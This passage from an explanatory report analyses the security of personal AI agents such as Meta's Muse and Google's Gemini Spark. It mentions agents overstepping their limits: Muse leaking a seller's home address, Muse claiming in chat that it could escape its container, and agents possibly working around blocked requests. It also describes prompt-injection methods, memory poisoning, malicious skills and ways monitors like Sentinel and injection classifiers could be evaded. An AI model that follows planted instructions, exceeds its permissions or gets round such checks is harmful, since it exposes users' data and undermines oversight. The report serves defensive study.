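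AI agents that worked in teams, shared notes and built on each other's best attempts could reliably trick models that had done well on public tests. Every model became easier to attack as the agents became more capable. The researchers had switched off the protections Gemini has outside the model, so the results do not give a failure rate for Spark. But they mean that a low score can go out of date even if the product does not change, because attackers get better models too.

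Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, found higher average attack success rates. They tested 19 models, most of them older or smaller than those above, on long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with rates from 3.2% to 41.9% depending on the model. On a set of especially vulnerable cases, better instructions in the prompt cut the rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, whereas filters designed for chatbots left it at about 44%. These attacks did not adapt to the defence, so the gain from better instructions might not last. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so users may never learn of an attack that their agent resisted.

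### What repeated exposure does to a small risk

A user's risk depends on how many malicious messages the agent reads and how likely each one is to succeed. Suppose each message succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Then all n messages fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

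| Success rate per message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Here n is the number of malicious messages the agent actually reads, which is probably small for most people today. It could grow quickly if such attacks became as cheap and common as spam. The bottom row is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate, and the top row matches Fable 5.1's. The difference between the two rows matters a great deal at 100 messages but less at 1,000.

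The formula's strong assumption that attempts are independent does not fit test results well. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it controlled a computer through the screen without safeguards. One attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, while the formula predicts practically 100%.

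The likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard cases. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula gives a 99% chance of success after 100 attempts. The real figure is 10%, because more attempts help only in the one vulnerable scenario. The formula therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who keeps repeating similar attempts, but it can understate the danger from one who learns from each failure.

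If an attacker sends a message with a 0.1% chance of success to a million mailboxes, the expected number of victims is 1,000, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But the agents may all run on the same model, in which case they will tend to fail on the same messages. Most malicious messages would then probably work on almost nobody, while an occasional one could work on a large share of recipients.

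A long run of failed attacks is only limited evidence that an agent is safe. Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts, and he accepted that training now makes these attacks much harder. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.05% (at 95% confidence), or 500 victims if a million mailboxes were each attacked once. Willison himself cautions that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed, and he still advises against deploying a system in which prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

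### False memories planted for later

An attack can also outlast the conversation. If the planted text gets the agent to save a note, the software may load that note into later tasks, when the email is no longer in view. Suppose a newsletter gets the agent to save a new bank account number for the user's landlord. The agent might not use the number until the rent is due three weeks later, and the user would have no reason to connect the payment with the newsletter.

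Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an injection could copy itself into a model's memory. By 2025 a security researcher had shown this was possible with "Saved Info", part of Gemini's long-term memory. Nassi and colleagues included the attack in their analysis but rated it a low risk, because the only harm they considered was disinformation. The rating would presumably be higher for an agent that can spend money.

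They suggest stopping the assistant from updating its memory once it has read anything from outside. This defence is sensible for a chatbot that saves a few preferences, but it would disable one of Muse's main features. Muse reportedly updates its person pages every hour from the user's messages and emails, so anyone who can email the user can supply material for its memory. The published investigations of Muse's memory did not report such an attack.

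Memory also weakens the Rule of Two, because the rule applies only to a single session. A developer might let an agent read the web in one session and open private files in a new one, so that it never has all three properties at once. But a note saved in the first session can bring a stranger's text into the second.

Planted text can also persist without entering the agent's memory. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out that a malicious calendar entry can take effect when the user asks about their events, though not every time. Starting a new chat does not remove the entry, so the user has to delete it.

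### Malicious add-ons

An agent can also receive an attacker's instructions through a malicious add-on that the user installs, rather than by coming across them during another task. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are folders of instructions that may also include code, and people share them through a public site, ClawHub. A skill for tracking parcels might explain how to find order numbers in a mailbox and look them up with each courier. The agent treats these instructions as guidance from its owner, so attackers do not have to disguise them as something else the way they would with a hidden paragraph in an email.

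In February 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. Most had users install a program the skill supposedly needed, which was actually malware that stole passwords and other data. This was an old trick on the user more than an attack on the model. But OpenClaw runs on its owner's hardware, often with access to files and accounts, so the infected machines were likely to hold valuable data.

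OpenClaw has since begun scanning skills for malware, but scanning works best on recognisable harmful code, and a skill can do damage without any. For example, a skill could include an instruction in plain English to copy every invoice to an outside address. A conventional virus scanner would find nothing to match in that instruction, and a legitimate bookkeeping skill might include a very similar one.

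Add-ons that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. Willison worries that the Model Context Protocol, the standard that Spark uses for its custom apps, encourages people to mix tools from different sources. One tool might read private files, another might bring in text from strangers and a third might post to a website. A user who connects all three has assembled the lethal trifecta, and the company behind each tool sees only its own part.

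## How does Meta try to contain Muse, and has it worked?

Meta designed Muse assuming that someone will eventually trick the model. It trained the model to resist prompt injection and put several layers of ordinary software around the agent to limit what it could do if hijacked. Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" and that Meta expects these layers to make them rarer and less damaging. He admits that when Meta's employees first let the agent run unattended in their inboxes, it "didn't always work out as planned".

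Meta's layers of protection make theft harder, especially theft of passwords. But researchers have found ways past some of the layers, and several of Muse's best-known failures did not involve a break-in.

*Meta just launched its most important product since WhatsApp and Instagram* (UncoverAlpha, 2026) explains much of the technical detail. The enthusiastic investment newsletter calls Muse's design "the most paranoid architecture in the market", but its description follows Meta's own. Both accounts cover Muse as it was at launch.

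### A separate machine for each user

Each user's agent runs in its own virtual machine (a Muse Secure VM), with a browser, storage and enough processing power to compile code. The VM also holds the user's files and the credentials for connected services. A program called a hypervisor divides each physical server into VMs and prevents them from reading one another's memory.

Each person's Muse runs in a separate virtual machine, so a malicious web page that hijacks one agent can't reach other people's data, even on the same server. An attacker who wants many people's mailboxes has to hijack each person's agent separately.

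The VM does not protect users from their own agent if the model is hijacked, because the model and the user's files are inside the same machine. It also does not limit what the agent does on other systems, so an agent with write access to Gmail can empty a folder on Google's servers from inside its VM. And since many VMs depend on the same hypervisor, a flaw in the hypervisor could expose all of them.

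### The container inside the machine

Within the VM, Meta runs the agent in a container. Linux restricts the programs in a container to their own files and network connection. A container is a weaker barrier than a VM because the programs inside it share a kernel, the core of the operating system, with the programs outside. Sheasha describes this setup as two isolated security domains on one machine.

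Muse needs a lot of freedom inside its container because it installs tools and runs code it has just written. It can even act there as root, the Linux account that normally has unlimited power. But Linux treats the container's root account as an ordinary user on the host, the part of the VM outside the container. A hijacked agent could therefore wreck its own workspace but should not be able to switch off a safety check on the host. Meta also prevents programs in the container from inspecting other programs' memory or reconfiguring the network. It blocks io_uring, a fast way of reading and writing data that has had many security flaws.

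Meta uses the host to run the services that an attacker would most want to tamper with, including the credential store and the models and classifiers that inspect everything going into and out of the main model. A check on the host would still apply if it dropped out of the model's context, unlike the instruction to wait that Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent lost.

An attacker could get from the container to the host through a flaw in the shared kernel, but often wouldn't need to. Sheasha says Meta keeps more sensitive data on the host, but the user's workspace and files are in the container, where a hijacked agent can read them directly.

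### Passwords and payment cards

When someone connects Gmail to an agent, Google issues a token, a string of characters that proves the user has granted access. Anyone who copies the token can generally use the mailbox until the token expires or the user revokes it. According to UncoverAlpha, programs in Muse's container only hold a fake token, and a service on the host swaps in the real one when a request leaves the VM. Mathrubhumi, an Indian newspaper, also describes these fake tokens.

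When Muse logs in to a website through its browser, the host enters the username and password directly into the login form. The model works from a simplified outline of the page and cannot run scripts on it, which blocks one way of reading the password back from the form.

Similarly, Stripe's Link issues single-use card numbers that keep the real card details from the agent, according to SiliconANGLE. Each number works only at one shop, for one amount and for a limited time. If a shop already has the user's card on file, Muse must show the user the exact details and get approval before checking out.

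Meta also removes one-time passcodes, password reset links and login links from the email that Muse reads. This matters because someone who can read those messages can often take over the user's other accounts, including ones never connected to the agent.

These protections are the strongest part of the design. An attacker cannot use an email to make Muse print passwords it doesn't have. But an attacker who controls the agent may not need the password. Muse can search the mailbox with its fake token, and the host will add the real one whether the user or a stranger's email prompted the search. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for the wrong person. Keeping the real token out of reach does limit how long the damage lasts, because the attacker loses access to the mailbox once the agent stops following the planted instructions.

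The filter for login codes may also have a gap. UncoverAlpha describes it as part of the email connector, but many services send codes by text message. On Android, those messages appear as notifications, which Muse can read if the user allows it. It is unclear whether Meta also filters codes from notifications.

### Sentinel

Sentinel reviews everything Muse tries to send to the internet and can allow a request, block it or refer it to the user. Muse cannot override Sentinel. Mathrubhumi reports that Sentinel stops Muse before high-risk actions such as transferring money, completing a purchase or sending an email.

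According to UncoverAlpha, Sentinel checks the destination's name and network address, the type of request, the full path and the decoded contents. A filter that checked only the site's name would miss data hidden in the rest of a web address.

A browser can make hundreds of requests to load one page, so Sentinel cannot prompt the user about each one. Meta instead tracks which programs have handled private data. Every program that Muse starts is "clean" until it reads the user's personal data, and "tainted" afterward. Sentinel can automatically allow low-risk requests from clean programs, while requests from tainted ones must go through the approval process. For example, a program that checks tomorrow's weather can go ahead, but one that has opened a tax return should not be able to contact a website without review.

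The limits therefore tighten when a program reads personal data, but not when it reads untrusted content such as a stranger's email. This makes sense for preventing data theft, because a program can't leak private data it hasn't read. It does less to prevent sabotage, which may not require private data. For example, a malicious web page might get Muse to post an insulting review in the user's name, and Meta would have to rely on its other checks to stop that.

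Private data may also be hard to track once the model has read it. For example, one program might retrieve a hotel booking, and the model might copy the dates into a request it makes through another program. If the second program starts without any private data, Sentinel might not treat the dates as private unless Meta also tracks what the model has read. It is unclear from UncoverAlpha's description whether Meta does this.

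Everyday services are also difficult to monitor. Sentinel cannot simply block Google Drive for a user who has connected it, but an attacker could send stolen files to their own Drive account. To tell a backup from a theft, Sentinel would have to check whose account is receiving the files.

UncoverAlpha and Mathrubhumi both call Sentinel an agent, which suggests that a language model may make some of its decisions. If so, attackers could write text to manipulate Sentinel as well as Muse. Nasr and colleagues got past most of the model-based defences they tested by adapting their attacks, so Sentinel's fixed rules are probably more dependable than any judgement it makes about meaning.

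### One attempted theft

The burglar's newsletter, with its hidden request for the user's next hotel booking, would have to get through most of these layers.

Muse fetches the newsletter from Gmail. The filter for login codes lets it through because it contains no codes. The software labels the text as untrusted, and the classifiers on the host examine it. They would probably catch a crude attempt, but a paragraph that reads like ordinary instructions for handling a newsletter might get past them.

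The model then reads the text. UncoverAlpha reports that Meta considers Muse Spark 1.3 close to the state of the art at resisting prompt injection in its internal tests. Some attacks still succeeded against Muse Spark in Gray Swan's July benchmark. Suppose this attempt works.

Muse searches the mailbox for hotel bookings. The host supplies the real token, and Gmail returns the hotel's confirmation. The design is unlikely to prevent this step, because the user connected Muse to Gmail partly so that it could search the mailbox.

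The burglar still has to get the dates out. If Muse tries to email them, Sentinel should refer the message to the user, who may notice that she doesn't know the recipient. If Muse puts the dates in a web address instead, Sentinel should treat the request as tainted and hold it. The user can stop the theft by declining, but if she has seen too many prompts, she may approve this one out of habit.

Other planted instructions would meet different obstacles:

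| What the attacker wants from Muse | Main obstacle | How the attack could still work |
|---|---|---|
| The mailbox password or token | Muse holds only a fake token | A flaw gives the attacker access to the host |
| A bank's login code | Meta removes codes from email | The filter misses an unusual message |
| A gift card bought with the user's money | The user has to approve the purchase | The user approves without checking |
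| Another user's email | Each user has a separate VM | A flaw in the hypervisor connects the VMs |
| The user's home address, in a Marketplace chat | Possibly none, if the user lets Muse reply to buyers | The attacker simply asks for it |

Several imperfect layers can add up to good protection, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifiers miss 10% of malicious messages, the model follows 2% of those that reach it, and 5% of the resulting requests get past both Sentinel and the user. If the three rates are independent, 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.05 gives one successful attack in 10,000 messages. But wording that works on the model may well get past the classifiers too, since both process language and are trained on similar attacks. If the classifiers missed every message that the model would follow, they would add no protection, and the rate would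 rise to one in 1,000.

### Flaws found by staff and researchers

#### Escapes from the VM

The most serious known flaws were in the outermost layer. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, a 404 Media article by Koebler (2026), reported that Meta's engineers found several vulnerabilities in the weeks before the launch. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user break out of their VM and read sensitive internal Meta databases. Several were in the Linux virtualisation software that Muse depends on, and at least one was related to a flaw that came to light in July.

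The problem reached Mark Zuckerberg, and security teams worked nights and weekends to fix it. In an internal post on 18 September, three Meta executives described "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" (KVM is the hypervisor built into Linux). They wrote that their teams had reduced what Muse agents could reach and restricted which network destinations their host servers could connect to. These restrictions also limit what an attacker who escapes in some new way can connect to.

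The executives said this work began on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched on 8 September, so some of the work apparently continued after the public began using it. Koebler quoted an unnamed source at Meta who complained of "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch". The source also said that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable.

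That warning deserves some weight because it came from inside Meta and Koebler also saw internal documents about the flaws. But it is one person's summary of what colleagues believe, and security engineers tend to be pessimistic. Koebler notes that a rush of fixes before a major launch is not necessarily unusual. A Meta spokesperson told 404 Media that the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

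The executives also called hosting agents for the public "a fundamentally different paradigm". Cloud companies such as Amazon have let strangers run code on their servers for about two decades. Meta's data centres have mostly run Meta's own software, so the company has less experience defending them against users.

#### Access to a user's VM

After the launch, an outside researcher reported a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's VM, including the emails and files on it. *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, relays the details from an internal incident report that The Information had reviewed. Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. It did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment.

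Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of five levels, which it typically uses for incidents with significant impact. Reuters wrote that Meta "initially" gave this rating, which implies that it later changed, but did not report the new one. The rating could be reasonable if the scale measures harm that has already happened and nobody had used the flaw. It may still seem low for a flaw that exposes someone's whole mailbox, since users would probably care more about what an attacker could have done.

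The warning is a little odd as a remedy, because it can only help if the user plays some part in the attack, such as by agreeing to something they should refuse. That would make the flaw harder to exploit on a large scale, but it would also leave the user responsible for spotting the attack.

#### The Mac app

Patrick Wardle, who has advised people not to install Muse, disclosed a flaw in its Mac app on 21 September. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reported that malware already on a user's Mac could take over the agent without any special permission from the operating system. Wardle demonstrated this by using a hijacked Muse session to get the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it. Meta fixed the app within a day by removing the setting that made the attack possible.

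Meta deserves credit for fixing this quickly. Malware on a Mac can do a lot of harm without Muse, but in this case it could also reach a phone it had not infected. The container and the separate VMs offer little protection against an attacker posing as the agent's owner, because they are meant to restrain the agent. Commands that arrive with the owner's credentials look legitimate to everything inside the VM.

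Columbus also found that companies' security teams had no central way to see what Muse could access. An employee who connects a work mailbox to Muse may therefore expose an employer that does not know the agent has access.

#### A malicious web page

*Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in November, researchers at the security firm NebuSec combined several flaws so that a single malicious web page gave access to a Muse user's private chats. According to *ИИ больше нельзя верить* (Antipov, 2026), the page also made Muse rewrite its own memories, and Sentinel did not stop the chats from going to an outside server.

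This finding counts most against the design, because Sentinel exists to stop private data from leaving in this way. Sentinel may have classified the traffic as harmless, or the attack may have bypassed it. A bypass would be more worrying, since Meta's design depends on all outgoing traffic passing through Sentinel.

Blocking the web page would not correct the altered memories. A user who learned of such an attack would also need to check what Muse had written about them and their contacts.

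#### Exporting Muse's files

Meta and some outside observers disagree about whether one of Muse's abilities is a flaw. James (2026), in *I asked Meta’s Muse for its filesystem*, describes how Peter James asked Muse to archive all the files it could see and send them to his Google Drive. Muse did so. The archive was 6.8 GB when unpacked and appeared to contain the whole file system of the Linux environment in which his agent ran. It included:

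- memory files and activity logs, with records of 113 subagents (helper agents that Muse starts for parts of a task)
- about 20 internal guides to subjects such as payments, credentials and data handling
- instructions and code for about 68 skills
- configuration files that mentioned services Muse did not yet support, such as Slack and Dropbox
- SSH keys, which people use to log in to other computers remotely

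James reported this through Meta's bug bounty and did not publish the archive. He was concerned that internal files and sensitive material could leave the system through an ordinary conversation and a connected storage service. He did not establish whether the SSH keys worked or what they might open, and he did not break out of the container. Muse wrote in the chat that it could escape, but James treated that claim as unverified.

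Meta regards users' access to Muse's files as a feature, and there is a good case for this. If Meta blocked access, users would know less about what Muse had recorded about them, and Meta would still hold the data. Meta also designed the container on the assumption that an attacker could obtain anything in it, so the real credentials are stored elsewhere.

James's concern is still reasonable, because an attacker who hijacked Muse could also tell it to compress its entire workspace and upload it to a storage service. If that worked, the attacker could steal everything at once. James sent the files to his own account, so his test does not show whether Sentinel would have stopped a transfer to someone else's. Meta could keep the feature and reduce the risk by requiring the user to confirm every large export and allowing exports only to the user's own accounts. It should also explain what the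 SSH keys are for. If they give access to anything outside the user's own VM, they should not have been in the container.

### What the bug bounty can show

Meta pays outsiders who find flaws in Muse and report them privately. The programme was open only to invited researchers before the launch, and Meta opened it to everyone on 8 September. A valid report can earn up to $300,000. Koebler reports that this maximum is for a VM escape and is the highest on Meta's bug bounty website. A successful prompt injection that affects one user can earn up to $130,000. On the page for Muse, Meta describes the worst category as "Compromise of Meta production and users beyond Muse".

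These sums are upper limits. Under its general bounty rules, the *Payout guidelines*, Meta reduces a payment when mitigating factors make a flaw less serious, and its own team decides by how much. A prompt injection that works only after the user ignores a warning might therefore earn much less than $130,000.

The bounty has been useful, since it brought in a report of the flaw that exposed users' VMs. Meta also offers a large reward for a prompt injection attack on a single person. It presumably expects successful reports to be rare, because paying many rewards of that size would be very expensive.

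A bug bounty can reveal flaws, but it can't prove that a system is secure. If nobody claims a reward for a month, the system may be secure, or the best attackers may be working on something else or selling what they find elsewhere. A bounty also doesn't show how often attacks succeed, because researchers report the attempts that worked and have little reason to describe the ones that failed. Meta could make the results more informative by publishing how many people took part, how many valid reports they made and how long each fix took.

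Private reporting also means that users may never hear about a flaw. The VM flaw was not public until The Information obtained the internal report. Companies have good reason to keep a flaw secret until they fix it, but users then need to know whether their data was at risk.

### Harm through permitted channels

Even if every layer worked perfectly, Muse could still harm its user by doing something it has permission to do. *Meta's Muse AI surprises users*, a security newsletter from Freedom of the Press Foundation, a nonprofit that supports journalists, warns that an agent with wide access may not do exactly what the user wants. It cites Matt Robb's keyboard sale and the columnist who said Muse had read his private messages without explicit permission.

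In the keyboard sale, Robb had reportedly allowed Muse to answer buyers, so it didn't need to break out of its container or steal a password. A check on whether the destination was permitted would also have found nothing wrong.

Meta could address some of these cases with fixed rules. It already removes login codes from email, and it could also hold any outgoing message that contains the user's home address until the user approves it. That rule would have caught the message to Robb's buyer, but not the false statement that Robb was at home, because no filter can determine from the words alone whether that is true.

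### The safeguards in Muse Wonder

Where no fixed rule applies, Meta relies on the model's judgement. In October it introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, two models for agents that handle tasks such as preparing insurance claims and reviewing leases. Meta trained them not to share private information without permission and to refuse requests that would help someone cause harm, according to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026). The company calls Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that best follows the intentions of its makers and users, and has promised a fuller safety report.

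Meta assessed three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and humans losing control of AI systems. It could not rule out that, without safeguards, the models would reach its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards, it rated the risk as moderate or lower in all three areas. Meta also published results from a test of whether the models refuse to help with cyberattacks.

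These ratings mainly cover deliberate misuse of the model and disasters on a much larger scale, so they are of little use for judging the risks to someone who connects a mailbox. A model that refuses every request to write malware could still follow instructions in a newsletter and forward the user's hotel booking to a burglar. More useful figures for a personal agent would be how often prompt injection succeeds, with and without Sentinel, and how often the model reveals private details that a task does not require.

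Some of the new features could be both useful and risky. Active Memory carries details from one conversation to the next, which may help an agent remember an instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything", but may also preserve a false note for longer. Active Focus trains the models to try other approaches when they run into difficulties. This is useful when a website fails to load, but an agent might also look for a way around a blocked request. Meta says the models should ask for clarification and check with users before important actions, which would reduce this risk if they do so reliably.

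Meta acknowledges that the models can give inaccurate or biased answers and make errors in multi-step reasoning. Their performance also varies with the language and the system around them, so Meta's test results may not apply to every product that uses them. The company recommends that a person confirm any irreversible action, which is close to what it advised in its Rule of Two a year earlier.

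## How does Google protect Gemini Spark?

Google, like Meta, expects users to catch some of their agent's mistakes. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* calls Spark "an experimental feature in early development" and tells users that their active supervision is the most important protection against risk. Google also lists safeguards in the software but warns that they do not guarantee protection.

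Google has published far more about protecting Gemini in general, and about agents in its Chrome browser, than about Spark. Some of that work probably protects Spark too, but it is often unclear how much.

### Where Spark runs and what it can reach

Spark has a remote browser and a remote computer for running code. The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026) reported that Spark runs on dedicated virtual machines in Google Cloud. Once the user links Workspace to Gemini, Spark can reach Gmail, Calendar and Drive through Google's own connections. It can also use contacts, photos, Maps, Flights, YouTube, third-party apps and any custom app the user adds. Google says that on a Mac, Spark can open only the files its user permits.

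The most detailed public description of Spark's machines is in *Everything Google Cloud customers need to know coming out of Google I/O*, which covers the version for businesses. According to Kurian (2026), each task runs in a fresh virtual machine that exists only for that task. All traffic passes through a gateway that enforces the company's rules against confidential data leaving, and the agent never sees the user's credentials. The day after the announcement, Willison (2026) looked for an explanation of how Google would deal with prompt injection in Spark, and Kurian's description was the best he could find. He hoped Google had made the product "bullet-proof", given how much sensitive data people were about to put through it.

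Spark for consumers appears to differ in at least one respect, because Google keeps cookies from the remote browser and files from the remote computer for later sessions. This saves the user from signing in again, but it could also help an attacker. Google warns that planted text might get Spark to run a malicious command or install compromised software that continues to steal data. It suggests clearing the remote browser and computer to protect against this, which is reasonable, but a user who hasn't noticed an attack has no particular reason to do so.

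Spark can also browse through Chrome on the user's own computer, where it can open every site the user is signed in to. The remote browser is safer at first, because a task stops at a sign-in page until the user takes over. It becomes less safe as the user signs in to more sites, because it saves the cookies. If the user closes their laptop halfway through a task in Chrome, Spark may continue in the remote browser.

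Pressing Stop in Chrome's side panel stops Spark from browsing there but doesn't cancel the task. Gemini then looks for a way to continue and may switch to the remote browser or another tool. To cancel the task, the user has to press a different Stop button, in Spark's own text box. Someone trying to halt an agent in a hurry, as Summer Yue was, could easily press the wrong one.

The Next Web also reported that people can give Spark tasks by emailing a dedicated Gmail address. Google therefore has to verify who sent each message and separate the owner's request from any stranger's text that the owner forwards with it. Google has not explained in its user guidance how Spark does either.

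### Which actions need confirmation

Google designed Spark to ask the user before it:

- sends a message
- changes the user's data
- makes a purchase
- submits a web form
- signs in to a site with the user's Google account

Spark asks the user before each task that involves browsing, and the user can review which sites it plans to use. It can hand over the browser so that the user types passwords and card details directly into the page. It shows its planned edits before it changes a shared document.

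Google Tasks is an exception, because Gemini can change or delete many private to-do items at once without asking. Losing a to-do list is annoying but does little damage compared with sending an unwanted email.

How well these confirmations protect users depends on whether ordinary software enforces them or the model controls when they appear. In Workspace, Google uses fixed rules for confirmations. In Chrome, a fixed list of sensitive sites triggers some confirmations, and models help trigger others. Google has not said which of Spark's confirmations would still appear if an attacker took over the model.

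Google also advises against scheduling tasks that use sensitive information, because a user who is offline when the task runs may be unable to stop a mistake. This advice is hard to reconcile with how Google advertises Spark, since a parent who follows it might have to give up the automatic sorting of school emails that Google featured when it introduced Spark in Australia.

### Training Gemini to ignore planted instructions

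Google's most detailed evidence comes from an older model, Gemini 2.5. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacked its own models and then trained them on the results.

The researchers generated thousands of invented conversations in which Gemini had access to a secret, such as the user's passport number. The user then asked for a summary of an email or calendar event that contained an attacker's text. An attack succeeded if Gemini emailed the secret to the attacker or wrote it into the description of an event the attacker had shared. The attacker did not know the secret or the earlier conversation, so the same text had to work on many people.

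Three automated methods produced these texts. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a language model generates variations and the software keeps those that bring Gemini closest to the tool call the attacker wants. Actor-Critic pairs a model that generates attacks with another that suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random fragments of text to a plain request and keeps those that make the attack more likely to succeed.

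In every setting, at least one attack method found a text that worked against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of the test conversations. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

To train the next model, Gemini 2.5, the researchers collected successful attacks and paired each with a safe response, in which Gemini carried out the user's request and ignored the planted text. They trained the model on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the researchers could test whether the training also helped with a tool it did not cover. The table gives the success rate of the best text each method found when the secret was a passport number.

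| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%. Training nearly stopped attacks that depend on strings of nonsense but did much less against those in ordinary language. TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar. This is a bad sign for Spark, which gains new tools every few weeks and lets users add their own. Shi and colleagues think the gains against ordinary language were smaller partly because Gemini 2.5 is more capable, and they found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

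Attacks written for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Testing Gemini 2.5 with only those older attacks would have made it look safer than it was.

The researchers also added a simple warning after the outside text, telling Gemini not to expose private information. In the calendar test, this sharply cut TAP's success rate, to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on the trained Gemini 2.5. But a personal agent often has to share private information, such as when it gives a taxi company the user's name and phone number. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the warning hard to use in a real product.

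These figures show that training alone was not enough in 2025, but they are not failure rates for Spark, which launched on Gemini 3.5 Flash and has protections outside the model. In a post about the research, Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged that "determined attackers might still find new vulnerabilities" and said it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. In experiments by Kurakin and colleagues in autumn 2026, teams of AI agents reliably tricked recent Gemini models, which suggests that Google DeepMind's warning still applies.

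### Filters on incoming content and outgoing links

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes several protections around the model in the Gemini app and Workspace. Spark probably benefits from them because it is part of the Gemini app and reads Workspace data, but Google published the description almost a year before it unveiled Spark.

The burglar's newsletter, with its hidden request for the user's hotel booking, would first have to get past Gmail's filters, which Google says block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Classifiers trained on known attacks would then examine the text. If they flagged the hidden paragraph, Gemini could leave the newsletter out of its summary or refuse to produce a summary. Google says Gemini in Workspace also warns the user that the content has security risks. If the classifiers missed the paragraph,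 Gemini would read it along with added reminders to stick to the user's task.

Google also filters Gemini's answers. Gemini does not load images from outside addresses, which blocks one way to send stolen data out. It replaces suspicious links with a notice that it has removed them. Google identifies these links with Safe Browsing, its service for detecting dangerous websites, which may not recognise a site that an attacker set up the same day.

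Blocking content can also cause problems. A parent could miss a school email because a classifier mistook it for an attack. Someone could also send an obviously malicious message in the hope that Gemini will refuse to summarise the rest of the inbox, which would be a nuisance but much less harmful than theft.

According to *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), a central policy engine now controls Workspace's fixed rules on confirmations, links and "tool chaining" (using one tool after another). In the 2025 invitation attacks, text from a calendar event led to a command to open the windows. A rule on tool chaining could stop this. When Google learns of a new attack, it can change the rules faster than it can retrain a model.

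Gavish writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google generates variations of each attack it discovers and uses them to retrain its filters. It then runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs, with and without a defence, to measure how much the defence helps. This is a good way to test a whole product, but Gavish gives no results.

### How Chrome restrains an agent

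On 30 July 2026, Google connected Spark directly to Chrome, starting in the United States. Chrome's security team had published its design for agents in December 2025, in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). The design puts several checks around the planner, the model that reads web pages and chooses each step.

Suppose a user asks the agent to order more printer ink, and an attacker has planted instructions in a customer review on the shop's page. The instructions tell the agent to open the user's webmail, copy a bank statement and paste it into the form for a new review.

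A classifier scans the page for prompt injection while the planner works, and can block any action based on text it flags as malicious. If the classifier misses the review and the planner follows the instructions, the agent must still reach the webmail site. Chrome gives each task a set of relevant sites, and a separate function determines whether to add another. This function does not receive untrusted web content, so the review cannot influence it directly. It should not add the webmail site, because webmail is unrelated to buying ink.

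A second model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, compares every proposed action with the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the web page. Writing a review doesn't serve the goal of buying ink, so the critic should veto that step as well. After a veto, the critic sends the planner the reason, and the planner tries something else or returns control to the user.

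Chrome's full design has one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The agent could, for example, read a price comparison site but not enter data there. Chrome at first used a simpler version with only the second list. Parker said Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before adjusting them.

Some of Chrome's protections are fixed rules. If the planner generates a web address, Chrome checks that the address is known and public. This should stop an attacker from hiding hotel dates in an address, however persuasive the planted text is. Chrome also prompts the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a saved password. The model has no direct access to the passwords.

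The critic is good at detecting actions unrelated to the task, but it would be less effective against an attack that stays close to the task. For example, a planted review might lead the planner to choose an overpriced ink cartridge, and adding ink to the basket would still match the user's goal. The limits on sites have a similar gap. If the task is to answer webmail, the agent needs to read and write on the webmail site, so these limits would not stop it from sending a bank statement to a stranger. The user would then depend on the critic or on a request for confirmation.

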